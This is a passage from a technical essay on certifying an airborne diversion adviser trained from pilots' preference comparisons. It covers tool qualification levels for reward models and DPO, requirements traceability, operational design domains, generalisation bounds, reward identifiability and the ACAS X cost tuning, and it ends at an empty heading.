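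The applicant could verify the finished policy instead, much as developers test a compiled program rather than the compiler. This works only if the applicant can judge the policy against something other than the reward model. An ordinary program can check part of the policy's behaviour by comparing every test plan with written limits on runway length and landing fuel. But the applicant needs other pilots to judge whether a plan is better than the alternatives, and they can review only a sample.

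Testing only a sample of inputs does not necessarily rule out the exemption. "Fully" plausibly means every requirement. It cannot mean every possible input, because testers of conventional software do not cover every input either. On that reading, the exemption can cover the reward model if the applicant has written requirements for the policy and an independent way to test each one. An applicant with neither is relying on the reward model's scores and should plan for TQL-3.

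### When it scores the tests

Pilots' time is expensive, so the applicant may want a reward model to grade the policy's plans during testing. If this model played no part in training, it cannot put an error into the policy, but it can approve a bad plan.

If the applicant claims credit only for the grading, criterion 3 applies. If the applicant also cancels simulator sessions with real crews because the grades were good, criterion 2 applies. Both lead to TQL-5 at DAL C, but at DAL B, cancelling the sessions would raise the level to TQL-4. Pothon notes that the requirements at TQL-4 must describe everything the tool does, with more detail on its architecture. Without that documentation, the applicant could still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but could then claim credit only for the plans the tool had graded.

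TQL-5 seems too low for a reward model. One of Pothon's examples of a criterion 3 tool is a program that checks source code against a coding standard. When the program's result looks wrong, an engineer can consult the standard to find out whether it is. The applicant has no such document for checking the reward model's grades.

EASA's proposed rules appear stricter on this point. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone regulation site, NPA 2025-07 excludes AI verification tools without independent human checks. That would rule out a reward model as the sole judge of a test.

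The September exemption is of little use here. The reward model saves pilots no work if they check every grade, and its output is not fully verified if they check only a sample. The applicant could still use the model without claiming credit for it, for instance to pick the 1,000 lowest-scoring plans out of 100,000 for pilots to examine first. But the applicant could not claim anything about the other 99,000 based on their scores.

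### When one reward model does both jobs

Testing the policy with the reward model that trained it would be the easiest option but a serious mistake, as a small example shows.

Suppose a flight can follow plan A or plan B, and 73% of pilots would choose A, which corresponds to a score gap of 1 in A's favour. Because of a quirk in the data, the reward model overrates B by 2, so B scores higher by 1. If the starting policy proposed the two plans equally often, training with τ = 0.1 again turns a gap of 1 into a near certainty, and the trained policy almost always chooses B. If the applicant then uses the same reward model to grade the policy, the policy passes more than 99.99% of the time, even though most pilots would choose A.

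Pothon describes multiple verification filters as one of DO-178C's main principles. If one check misses an error, another should catch it. Here the same reward model is used in training and testing, so the test can't find errors that the reward model introduced during training. Qualifying the reward model at TQL-3 makes such errors less likely, but the applicant still has only one of the two filters it claims. Developers can use the scores to confirm that training raised them, but an authority should give the scores no credit as evidence that the plans are good.

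New test situations do not solve the problem. EASA requires test data separate from the training data, and the applicant could satisfy that with thousands of emergencies that were absent from the policy's training. But the same reward model would still grade the results, with the same bias toward plan B.

A second reward model, trained on different pilots' comparisons, would be a real improvement. The applicant could split its 40 pilots into two groups of 20 and give each model 10,000 comparisons. But both groups used the same screen, so if it left out hospital opening hours, neither model could learn that a closed hospital is no use to a sick passenger. The second model also becomes less independent if developers keep adjusting the policy until that model's grades improve, because the model is then part of the policy's training. EASA similarly warns that test data may need replacing after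 developers return to an earlier step to fix a shortcoming.

### When there is no separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation leaves no separate reward model to classify. It rearranges the formula for the ideal policy, in which exp(score/τ) multiplies each starting probability, to give the score gap from the probabilities:

score gap between A and B = τ × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))]

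Here p is the probability that the trained policy proposes a plan, and p₀ is the same probability for the starting policy. Training fits this gap to the pilots' choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, just as it would fit the gap between a reward model's scores. For the pair on which 29 of 40 pilots chose A, if τ = 0.1 and the starting policy was equally likely to propose either plan, the policy that fits the choices exactly proposes A about 16,000 times as often as B.

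The training program still meets criterion 1 because it writes the parameters used in flight. At DAL C, the applicant must qualify it to TQL-3 unless independent tests of the policy make that unnecessary. The program includes the code for the formula above and the setting of τ. The starting policy also matters, because its probabilities enter the formula and an error in them shifts every gap. In this method, the pilots' judgments enter the product through the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. EASA asks applicants to record their choice of loss function and its link to the performance measures.

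Direct preference optimisation helps an auditor because every comparison used in training is on file and no model scores plans that pilots never saw. However, the applicant loses the chance to test a separate reward model's scores on unused comparisons before any policy learns from them. Under direct preference optimisation, the scores exist only as ratios of the policy's own probabilities. The applicant can still test them fairly against unused choices by pilots, but they are not an independent check on the policy's new plans because they come from the policy itself.

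### The decision for each version

The levels below assume DAL C. An authority could set a higher level for a learned tool than the existing criteria do.

| Version and item | Classification | Level | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: reward model aboard | Airborne software | DAL C, no TQL | Apply learning assurance to the model and DAL C software assurance to the program that runs it |
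| Version 1: program that trains the reward model | Tool, criterion 1 | TQL-3 | Qualify it, or verify the reward model fully by independent means |
| Version 2: policy aboard | Airborne software | DAL C, no TQL | Agree on a means of compliance for reinforcement learning |
| Version 2: reward model used only in training | Tool, criterion 1, together with the training program | TQL-3 | Qualify it, or test every policy requirement without using its scores |
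| Version 2: separate reward model used only in testing | Tool, criterion 3, or criterion 2 if other checks are dropped | TQL-5 | Add independent checks by pilots |
| Version 2: one reward model used in training and testing | Tool, criterion 1 | TQL-3 | Claim no credit for its test scores and find another judge |
| Version 2 retrained by direct preference optimisation | Policy is airborne software; training program is a tool, criterion 1 | DAL C for the policy, TQL-3 for the program | Qualify the program or test the policy independently, and control the comparisons, the starting policy and τ |

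## Trace requirements to a trained component

In Version 1 the reward model is airborne software at DAL C, so the applicant starts from DO-178C. EASA describes the standard's guidance as objectives, activities that satisfy them, and evidence that developers have met them. Rapita Systems counts no objectives at DAL E, 26 at DAL D, 62 at DAL C, 69 at DAL B and 71 at DAL A. The largest increase, from D to C, adds the objectives that are hardest to meet with learned components.

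### From a system requirement to a line of code

Developers following DO-178C work in stages from the purpose of the system down to the code. Systems engineers write the system requirements and allocate some of them to software. Software developers turn these into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They then write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the source code without further information. A compiler turns the source code into the executable program that goes on the aircraft. Testers write test cases from the requirements rather than from the code, so that a programmer's misunderstanding is not repeated in the tests.

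At every stage, developers record links in both directions. An auditor can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, the tests that check it and the results of those tests, or trace a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. According to Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, these links are meant to ensure that the code fulfils each requirement and that there is no extraneous code. Extraneous code matters because nobody has assessed what it could do in flight.

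Some requirements don't trace to a higher-level requirement because they come from choices developers made where the level above left them open. DO-178C calls these derived requirements. Developers must report them to the people doing the safety assessment, because a choice that looks technical may contribute to a failure condition.

Tests written from requirements can still leave some code unused. Developers therefore measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests ran. Unused code points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. The measure gets stricter with the level:

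| DAL | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Every statement, every decision both ways, and each condition's own effect on its decision |
| B | 69 | Every statement, and every decision both ways |
| C | 62 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | No structural coverage |
| E | 0 | No structural coverage |

Suppose a line of code excludes a runway if it is too short or closed. One test with a short runway runs every statement, which is enough at DAL C. DAL B also requires a test with a long, open runway, which the code keeps. DAL A adds a test with a long, closed runway to show that closure alone changes the outcome.

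### Excluding a short runway

An ordinary requirement of the diversion adviser shows the whole chain. The figures are assumptions.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The adviser must not offer an airport unless the aircraft can stop on one of its runways |
| High-level requirement | Calculate the landing distance from weight, wind and runway surface, add 15%, and exclude the runway if the result exceeds the available distance |
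| Low-level requirement | Multiply the calculated distance by 1.15; if the product is greater than the available distance, set the runway's status to "excluded" |
| Derived low-level requirement | If the database holds no distance for a runway, set its status to "excluded" |
| Source code | A check for missing data, a multiplication, a comparison and an assignment |
| Tests | For a calculated distance of 1,800 metres: keep a runway of 2,070 metres, exclude one of 2,069 metres, and exclude one with no recorded distance |

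The derived requirement exists because a programmer has to handle missing data and the system requirement doesn't cover it. A safety engineer might object to excluding the runway, even though it looks cautious, because over an ocean one gap in the database could remove the only airport within reach. If the engineer asked for a warning instead, the developers would follow the links down to the code and tests that have to change.

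The upward links expose code that no requirement calls for. Suppose an auditor finds a statement that excludes all military airfields and traces to no requirement. Since no test includes a military airfield, the coverage report also lists the statement as never run. The programmer may have had a good reason for excluding these airfields, but a crew with a fire on board may need to land at one. The applicant must either delete the statement or write a requirement for it and have safety engineers assess it.

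Specialists decided that 15% was the right margin when they validated the requirement. The links only trace that decision to the code and don't prove that it was correct.

### Where the links stop

The reward model ranks the airports that pass the runway check. Suppose it is a small neural network with 30 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output. It then has 6,209 weights, counting the constants added at each unit. The code that runs it is a short series of multiplications and additions, which developers can trace to a requirement to calculate the network correctly. But that requirement covers only the arithmetic, and the adviser's recommendations depend on the values of the weights, all of which the training program set.

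Suppose weight 4,017 is −0.38. No requirement led to that value, and changing it to −0.30 might move most scores a little and swap a few airports. SAE International and EUROCAE describe such a design as "not directly traceable to functional needs". Vidot and colleagues conclude that developers can no longer use traceability to show that the implementation is complete, and that the usual activities cannot rule out unexpected behaviour learned in training. Durand and colleagues point out that developers would have to map the training data itself to the requirements before they could trace a weight to one.

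A simpler model only partly solves this problem. If the score is a weighted sum of four features, an engineer can read the weights and see, for example, that each knot of crosswind lowers the score by 0.08. But she cannot trace that value to a requirement, because it came from the choices of 40 pilots and no requirement specifies 0.08 rather than 0.05.

Structural coverage gives no warning when it fails. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. If the applicant swapped "better" and "worse" in all 20,000 comparisons and retrained the model, it would tend to rank the worst airports first, but its code, trace links and 100% coverage would be unchanged.

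### Why existing standards suffice only at DAL D

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to meet DO-178C without repairing these links. Engineers train the network during system design, before software development begins. Programmers then treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, since it specifies exactly which multiplications and additions to code. The written requirements from which the engineers developed the network serve as the high-level requirements. The idea comes from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for software built from models.

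At DAL D, the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply, so nobody has to examine the layer that contains the untraceable weights. Developers still have to write high-level requirements, report the derived ones, define the architecture and test the executable program in normal and abnormal conditions. They can do all of this with ordinary text and tests.

The argument assumes that the network is trained by supervised learning and does not change in service, and that the ordinary software around it follows DO-178C in the usual way. It also assumes that the weights cannot be loaded onto the aircraft as a separate data file, like a configuration table. DO-178C allows such files but requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from their contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

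At DAL C, developers must show that the low-level requirements are accurate, that they trace to the high-level ones and that tests cover them. Running the network on test data can support some of these checks, much as simulation does under DO-331. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that such testing does not solve the traceability and coverage problems, so they claim success only for DAL D, one level below the diversion adviser's DAL C.

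Redesigning the adviser to bring it down to DAL D would not solve everything either, as a US project at that level suggests. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed on a means of compliance in an issue paper, and Collins described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. Pilots can ignore the function's recommendations, as they can the adviser's. But its small network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which engineers can run to see what the network should have recommended. The adviser's applicant has no such algorithm, and the DAL D argument still depends on high-level requirements that someone can write down and test.

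### Moving the end of the chain

At DAL C, the applicant needs a substitute for the missing trace links. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 gives the fullest guidance, under the name learning assurance, and EASA can already apply the paper's objectives to individual projects. Learning assurance keeps requirements and tests but stops tracing at a larger unit, the machine learning constituent, which is a level between the system and its individual software and hardware items.

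The applicant allocates safety, functional, operational and interface requirements to the constituent, tests it against them and shows that the tests cover every requirement. An auditor can therefore trace a requirement as far as the constituent's boundary. Within the constituent, the auditor examines evidence about data and training.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA turns this into a W, because developers verify a learned component once after training and again after converting it for the aircraft. For the reward model, the steps are:

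1. Write and validate the constituent's requirements, including its ODD and the required quality of its data.
2. Collect and prepare the comparisons, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the type of model, the loss function and the performance targets, then train the model, using the validation set to guide adjustments.
4. Test the trained model on the test set.
5. Convert the model for the aircraft's computer, under ordinary software assurance.
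6. Run the test set again on the converted model, and test the integrated constituent against its requirements.
7. Check that the data, tests and coverage analyses were complete, which EASA calls "verification of verification".

Repeating the test in step 6 is useful because conversion often rounds the weights, which can change the scores. If rounding moves each score by up to 0.05, two airports whose scores are less than 0.1 apart could swap places in the ranking. At a gap of 0.1, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 52.5% of pilots prefer the higher-scoring airport, so the applicant could reasonably accept the swap. EASA expects the applicant to include that tolerance in the requirements for the conversion.

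The W also produces many derived requirements, which EASA wants the applicant to validate and pass to the safety assessment. The short-runway rule had one, about missing data. For the reward model, they include the list of inputs, their permitted ranges and the design of the network. No system requirement specifies the time of day as an input, but if developers leave it out, the model cannot distinguish a night landing from a day landing at the same airport. In Version 2, the penalty strength τ would be another derived requirement. Safety engineers should see it even though it looks like a technical setting, because a low τ can turn a modest preference into a near certainty.

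Inside the constituent, tracing continues through the data. EASA asks that each data set be traceable to its sources through every intermediate step, and that each operation be reproducible. An auditor could then establish exactly which comparisons were used to train a given version of the model, but not which of them led it to rank airport A above airport B on a particular flight.

Durand and colleagues would require less. They propose that applicants trace at least the final model and the test set, and argue that these are enough for certification because the same training data could produce many different models. That is reasonable when the test answers are facts. But the adviser's test set consists of the same kind of judgments as its training set, so the two can share a bias that the test would not reveal. Records of how the applicant collected the comparisons might reveal it, so EASA's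 broader demand suits this component better.

### Describing the operating conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) replaces some of what a written specification used to provide. EASA distinguishes it from the operational domain (OD), which describes the conditions for the whole system. Car manufacturers use "ODD" for that system-level description, but in aviation the ODD applies to the constituent and contains more detail. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) requires the ODD to give both the range and the distribution of each operating parameter. Developers use it to set data requirements, to judge whether the data are complete and to define what happens when an input falls outside it.

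A few rows of the adviser's ODD might look like this:

| Parameter | Whole adviser (OD) | Reward model (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Flying time to the airport | Up to 180 minutes | Up to 120 minutes |
| Crosswind on landing | Up to 35 knots | Up to 35 knots |
| Reason for diverting | Any | Medical, technical, weather or low fuel, but not fire |
| Age of the weather report | Not specified | Up to 90 minutes |

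Where the ODD is narrower, the rest of the adviser must work without a score, perhaps by listing airports in order of distance. Ranges can also depend on each other. For example, an aircraft with one engine out flies more slowly and can no longer reach some airports.

Coverage of the ODD replaces coverage of the code. EASA describes one method, which divides each parameter into intervals and counts the data points in every combination. Suppose the ODD has ten parameters with five intervals each, and the applicant holds back 2,000 comparisons for testing. The 4,000 options in those comparisons would fill less than 0.1% of the 9.8 million combinations. When developers evaluate performance, EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of parameters, which is far easier. Each pair has 25 combinations, with an average of 160 test options in each. But a test set can cover every pair and still contain no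 case that combines a sick passenger, night and an old weather report. EASA also reports that judging completeness takes extensive expert work in most cases.

### Evidence of generalisation and robustness

Since no one can read the weights, the applicant must show that the model will perform on flights that were not in its training data. EASA asks for a numerical limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error rate seen in development and the one to expect in service. It gives this bound as an example:

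gap < √[(d × log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, d, measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit.

Suppose the applicant trains on 16,000 comparisons, keeps 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing, and sets δ at 5%. For a weighted sum of four features, d is 4 and the gap is below 5 percentage points. For the network, setting d to the number of weights, 6,209, probably understates it, and the bound is still 80 percentage points. A bound that large is useless because choosing between two airports at random is wrong only 50% of the time. EASA acknowledges that neural networks often need an unreasonable amount of training data to make such bounds small enough.

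EASA's alternative is to bound the error rate using only the test data, so the bound does not depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2,000 independent test comparisons would give the error rate to within about 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. Each pilot supplied about 50 of the adviser's comparisons, so they are not fully independent and the real margin is wider.

Robustness tests check how a component behaves when inputs change slightly, lie at the edge of the ODD or fall outside it. A runway detector should give the same answer despite some camera noise, because the runway has not moved. For the adviser, the right response depends on the change. One extra knot of crosswind should rarely matter, but a few kilograms of fuel may decide whether a flight lands with its legal reserve, and a good pilot may want the ranking to reverse at that point. The applicant therefore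 has to decide which small changes should matter before it can test for stability.

### Whether the ODD can stand in for traceability

Together, these pieces suggest that the weights may not need links to requirements if developers describe the ODD fully, collect data that represent it and show good performance throughout. This argument is fairly convincing for a runway detector. Every image within the ODD has an answer that a person can check, so labelled images that cover the ODD also come close to covering the function.

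Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA defines intended behaviour as the model's output for inputs inside the ODD, and unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside. By that definition, any ranking would count as intended if the flight was inside the ODD. The FAA also expects a measure of precision, which compares the model's output with the expected output in the data. The labels therefore determine whether an output is correct, while the ODD only sets the range of inputs over which this is judged.

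Training on preferences can add behaviour that no requirement covers. Suppose many of the 40 pilots favour airports where their airline has a base, and the reward model adds 0.8 to the score of such an airport. Between two otherwise equal airports, it then predicts that 69% of pilots will choose the base. In conventional code, an auditor could find the line that adds 0.8 and see that it traces to no requirement, but in the network the effect is spread over many weights, so there is no such line to find.

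The ODD does not help to find it. The applicant could list "airline base, yes or no" as a parameter and cover both values thoroughly without noticing the problem. The 0.8 would lower the model's error rate on the test set, because the pilots in the test share the preference. Testing small changes to the inputs would not reveal it either.

It may not even be a mistake. An airline base has mechanics and spare crews, which is a sensible reason to choose it when a hydraulic pump has failed but a poor one when a passenger is having a heart attack. Somebody has to decide when that reason should count. Traceability never made such decisions. Specialists chose the 15% landing margin, and the trace links only connected it to lower-level requirements, but that decision was at least written down. For the ranking, the applicant has a general instruction to put the better airport first, an ODD that lists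 the flights it applies to, and 20,000 choices where the more detailed requirements would normally be.

The applicant can recover part of the lost check by experiment. It can give the trained model pairs of airports that differ only in whether the airline has a base there, and compare the scores. If they differ by 0.8, safety engineers and pilots can allow this preference in technical diversions, forbid it in medical ones, and write a requirement and a test for each. The method finds only the preferences that someone thinks to look for, whereas an auditor of conventional code can start from any line and ask why it is there.

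## Write a specification for an objective learned from judgments

In aviation, choosing the 15% landing margin is a separate job from testing that the code applies it. Validation confirms that the requirements are correct and complete, while verification confirms that the product meets them. Siemens quotes similar definitions from DO-254, the standard for airborne electronic hardware. AFuzion's *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B* draws the same distinction for ARP4754B, SAE International's guideline for developing aircraft and their systems.

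Both jobs can go wrong. *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes* (DeSalvo and Fogarty, 2016) examined eight cases for the FAA and listed incorrect or missing requirements separately from faulty implementation of correct ones. Testers who work from a wrong requirement will pass a product with the same error.

With a reward model, it is easy to mistake verification for validation. If the model predicts new pilots' choices well on a test set, the applicant has verified that it reproduces such choices, but has not validated that a diversion adviser should reproduce them. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the latest revision is less prescriptive about methods and puts more emphasis on two-way traceability and engineering review, but reviewers still need a written requirement to review.

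### Whether "as qualified pilots would" is a requirement

The obvious requirement to write is "the reward model shall rank options as qualified pilots would". NASA's software handbook lists correctness, consistency and completeness among the qualities of good requirements, and a tester also needs a requirement to be unambiguous and testable. This requirement has problems with all five.

The requirement to choose "as qualified pilots would" is ambiguous because pilots disagree. For the pair of airports where 29 of 40 pilots chose A, it could mean that the model should rank A first or that it should predict a 73% share for A. If it means "follow the majority", it can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose 14 pilots rank three airports A, B, C from best to worst, 13 rank them B, C, A, and 13 rank them C, A, B. Then 27 pilots prefer A to B, 27 prefer B to C, and 26 prefer C to A, so any ranking of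 the three goes against the majority on at least one pair. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the three airports nearly equal scores, which hides this conflict.

It also does not cover a missing weather report, a flight outside the ODD, or a case where the pilots agree because none of them knows that the hospital closes at night.

A narrower version can be tested:

*When at least 75% of a panel of 40 pilots qualified on the aircraft type, seeing the same data as the model, prefer one of two options inside the ODD, the model shall give that option the higher score.*

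The requirement does not apply where fewer than 30 pilots agree, so the applicant needs other requirements for those cases. Which cases the requirement covers also depends on who is on the panel. If 73% of all qualified pilots prefer A, a randomly chosen panel of 40 will reach the threshold a little less than half the time. This is acceptable if the applicant fixes the panel and the threshold before testing.

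### What the comparisons leave open

More data would not close all of the gaps. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied what people's judgments can reveal about the reward function (the rule that assigns scores) behind them. A reward function is only partially identifiable if other reward functions would produce exactly the same data, so that even unlimited data could not distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless if all the functions that the data cannot distinguish lead to the same result in the intended use.

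The simplest case is that Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. This is harmless in version 1 of the adviser, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. It would become harmful if an engineer added a rule to hide every airport with a score below zero, because two models with identical predictions could then hide different airports.

The scale of the scores is less straightforward. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons can reveal more than consistent ones. If raters always choose the option with the higher score, their choices show only the order. If they err more often when the scores are close, in the way the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the error rate also shows the size of the gap. When all 40 pilots choose A, the gap could be 4 or 40. Version 1 ranks A first in both cases, but in Version 2 the gap affects how strongly training pushes the policy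 towards A. Skalse and colleagues also warn that this information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If pilots' disagreements do not follow the formula, the estimated gaps are partly a product of the formula.

Splitting a plan's score into scores for each leg of the route creates another ambiguity. Suppose the applicant adds 5 to every leg that ends at a certain waypoint and subtracts 5 from every leg that starts there. If later legs aren't discounted, a complete plan that passes through the waypoint keeps the same total, so comparisons of complete plans cannot reveal the change. This is potential shaping, which never alters the best policy. But an auditor who read the leg scores would wrongly conclude that pilots like flying to that waypoint.

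Ambiguity becomes dangerous when the adviser faces a kind of case that the comparisons did not include. Suppose that in all the medical comparisons, the airports with long runways also had a hospital nearby, and the others had neither. One model adds 1 to an airport's score for a long runway and nothing for a hospital, and another does the reverse. They make the same prediction for every medical comparison, so no test on such data can tell them apart. Then someone on a flight has a heart attack, and the pilot has to choose between a remote airfield with a long runway and a regional airport with a hospital and a shorter but adequate runway. The runway model predicts that 73% of pilots would choose the remote airfield, and the hospital model predicts 27%.

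A change in probabilities can cause a similar problem. Suppose a model scores each possible outcome of a plan, then averages those scores to score the plan. In every comparison involving a coastal airport, the chance that fog will close it is 10%. The table shows two sets of scores that fit the pilots' choices equally well.

| | Score if the airport stays open | Score if fog closes it | Plan's score at 10% fog | Plan's score at 40% fog |
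|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0 | −8.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Model 2 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

If an inland airport scores −1 in both models, the models agree about the coastal airport on an ordinary day and disagree on a foggy one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the data fix only the average over outcomes, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the probabilities of those outcomes change. They suggest learning from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. Here, the applicant could show pilots the same airport with several chances of fog. Two different chances are enough to fix both outcome scores.

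These results assume unlimited data and raters whose behavior exactly matches the learning method's assumptions. With 20,000 comparisons from real pilots, the applicant should expect more ambiguity than the theorems describe. The specification therefore needs to require that the model fit the pilots' choices and also to rule out some of the models that fit.

### Write the limits and learn the trade-offs

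Much of the diversion decision needs no learning. Ordinary code already excludes runways that are too short. Before the reward model scores any plans, the same code can also exclude those that would land with less than the legal fuel reserve, so the model can't trade that reserve for a better hospital.

For the airports that remain, pilots and engineers can often write down how the score should change when an input changes. Such a property has a definite meaning, and a tester can check it without knowing any correct score. A specification for the diversion adviser might include these requirements, in which the figures are assumptions:

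| No. | Requirement | Who could validate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exclude any plan that lands with less than the legal fuel reserve before scoring the rest | Performance engineers, from the operating rules |
| 2 | If all other inputs stay the same, more fuel on arrival never lowers a score | Pilots and performance engineers |
| 3 | If all other inputs stay the same, a stronger crosswind never raises a score | Pilots |
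| 4 | In a medical diversion between otherwise equal airports, the model predicts that at least 60% of pilots choose the one with a suitable open hospital nearby | Pilots and medical advisers |
| 5 | In a medical diversion between otherwise equal airports, the model predicts that no more than 52% of pilots choose the one where the airline has a base | Safety engineers and medical advisers |
| 6 | When at least 75% of the pilot panel prefer an option, it gets the higher score | The authority, before the panel meets |

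Requirements 4 and 5 use predicted shares of pilots because a bare score has no fixed meaning. They also settle questions that the comparisons left open. The runway model gives a nearby hospital no weight, so it predicts 50% and fails requirement 4, while the hospital model predicts 73% and passes. A model with the 0.8 bonus for an airline base predicts 69% and fails requirement 5. By setting requirement 5, the applicant has decided that the adviser should differ from its raters, and has recorded that decision in the specification, where an auditor can find it.

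Each of these requirements needs validation, even the ones that look obvious. Extra fuel on arrival is useful, but it also makes the aircraft heavier and the landing longer. If landing distance is a separate input, requirement 2 holds it constant and is probably right. Without that input, requirement 2 would be wrong, because a pilot facing a short, wet runway might sensibly prefer to arrive lighter. The engineers therefore need the list of inputs to validate requirement 2. Requirement 1 also has to specify what the crew should see when no plan meets the reserve, perhaps an unranked list with a warning.

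### What remains unspecified

The properties mostly specify whether more of a factor is better or worse, but not how to trade one factor against another, such as how many extra minutes of flying are worth accepting to avoid a knot of crosswind.

Suppose airport A is 30 minutes closer than airport B but has 20 knots more crosswind, and two models both subtract 0.03 from an airport's score for each minute of flying. One model also subtracts 0.03 for each knot of crosswind, so A scores 0.3 higher. The other subtracts 0.08 per knot, so B scores 0.7 higher. Both models can meet requirements 1 to 5, and if the panel splits 24 to 16, requirement 6 does not apply. The written requirements then give no reason to prefer either model, although the pilots' comparisons may.

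The applicant can at least write down the learned exchange rates after training. A pilot can dispute statements such as "one knot of crosswind counts as much as one minute of flying" or "one knot counts as much as 2.7 minutes." The applicant could treat the rates as derived requirements and give them to the safety engineers. A weighted sum of four features has only three independent rates to review. In a neural network, the rates can differ from one flight to the next, so a list of them covers only the flights someone chose to examine.

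### Collision avoidance from tuned costs

Aviation has already accepted one standard for a system whose behaviour comes from optimising a set of trade-offs. That system, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. It is intended to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners have carried since the 1990s.

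TCAS follows hand-written rules that engineers found hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one version with only a few changes took nearly six years to develop and validate. It also cites recordings in which more than 80% of TCAS alerts occurred during normal operations.

The ACAS X designers specified penalties instead of rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert. Safety is usually measured by near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. For vertical manoeuvres, the state of an encounter consists of the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until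 the aircraft are too close horizontally. A statistical model gives the probability of each next state, allowing for slow pilots and unpredictable intruders. A computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision to calculate the expected penalty for every advisory in every state.

The penalties assigned to near collisions and alerts determine when the system alerts. In an invented example, a near collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01. If doing nothing carries a 3% risk of a near collision and a climb alert reduces it to 0.5%, the expected penalty is 0.03 for doing nothing and 0.015 for alerting, so the system alerts. If the designers raise the penalty for an alert to 0.03, the expected penalty for alerting rises to 0.035 and the system does not alert.

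The calculation produces a large table of costs. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) gives its size as about 300 megabytes before compression, with up to 10 million states. Once a second, the system on the aircraft looks up the costs, weights them by its uncertainty about the other aircraft's position and chooses the advisory with the lowest weighted cost. During the flight, it also adds some costs for requirements that were hard to build into the table, such as discouraging descent at low altitude and preventing two aircraft from choosing incompatible manoeuvres. This resembles the division proposed for the diversion adviser, with explicit rules around an optimised core.

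The designers could see every cost in the system but did not foresee what it would do. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. The first version of ACAS X reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one simulated encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The team raised the cost of a reversal and gave any further reversal an infinite cost. By the last round, ACAS X reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS, and its risk of a near collision was 59% lower. The infinite cost is, in effect, a written requirement that allows no more than one reversal, and the team discovered that it needed this requirement by looking at individual encounters.

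The models used to build the table also had gaps. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that an early version issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways, because the designers had not modelled such approaches. The team later built a separate table for those approaches.

### Whose preferences set the costs

In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, Lepird (2015) used experts' comparisons to help decide how many extra alerts from ACAS X were worth a small gain in safety. Lepird's *Authors and Citation* page lists a journal article on the method by Lepird, Michael Owen and Mykel Kochenderfer.

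The experts compared whole designs, each described by its results on a set of safety and operational measures, rather than advisories in single encounters. Lepird's program started with the designers' guesses about how much each measure mattered and adjusted those weights to fit the experts' choices. He faced the same limit on scale as Skalse and colleagues, because doubling every weight in a weighted sum leaves every choice the same. He therefore judged the method by whether it found the right proportions between the weights.

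In a small trial with two measures, the designers gave 99% of the weight to avoiding near collisions and 1% to avoiding alerts. After an expert's comparisons, the weights were 51% and 49%. For the full system, the team tuned eight costs and recorded twelve measures. It showed five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential manufacturers and pilot associations. The experts said measure 12 needed improvement, and their choices raised its weight from 0.05 to 0.23. They also wanted measures 3 and 4 improved, and a further search with the new weights lowered these by about 6% and 8%.

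Lepird cautions that the second search might have found better designs even with the old weights, because it started where the first had ended. The team lacked the resources to run a comparison. He also withheld the names of the measures because the trade-offs were sensitive, so an outside reader cannot judge whether the experts chose well. An applicant could hardly withhold those names from a certification authority.

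### What the standard contains

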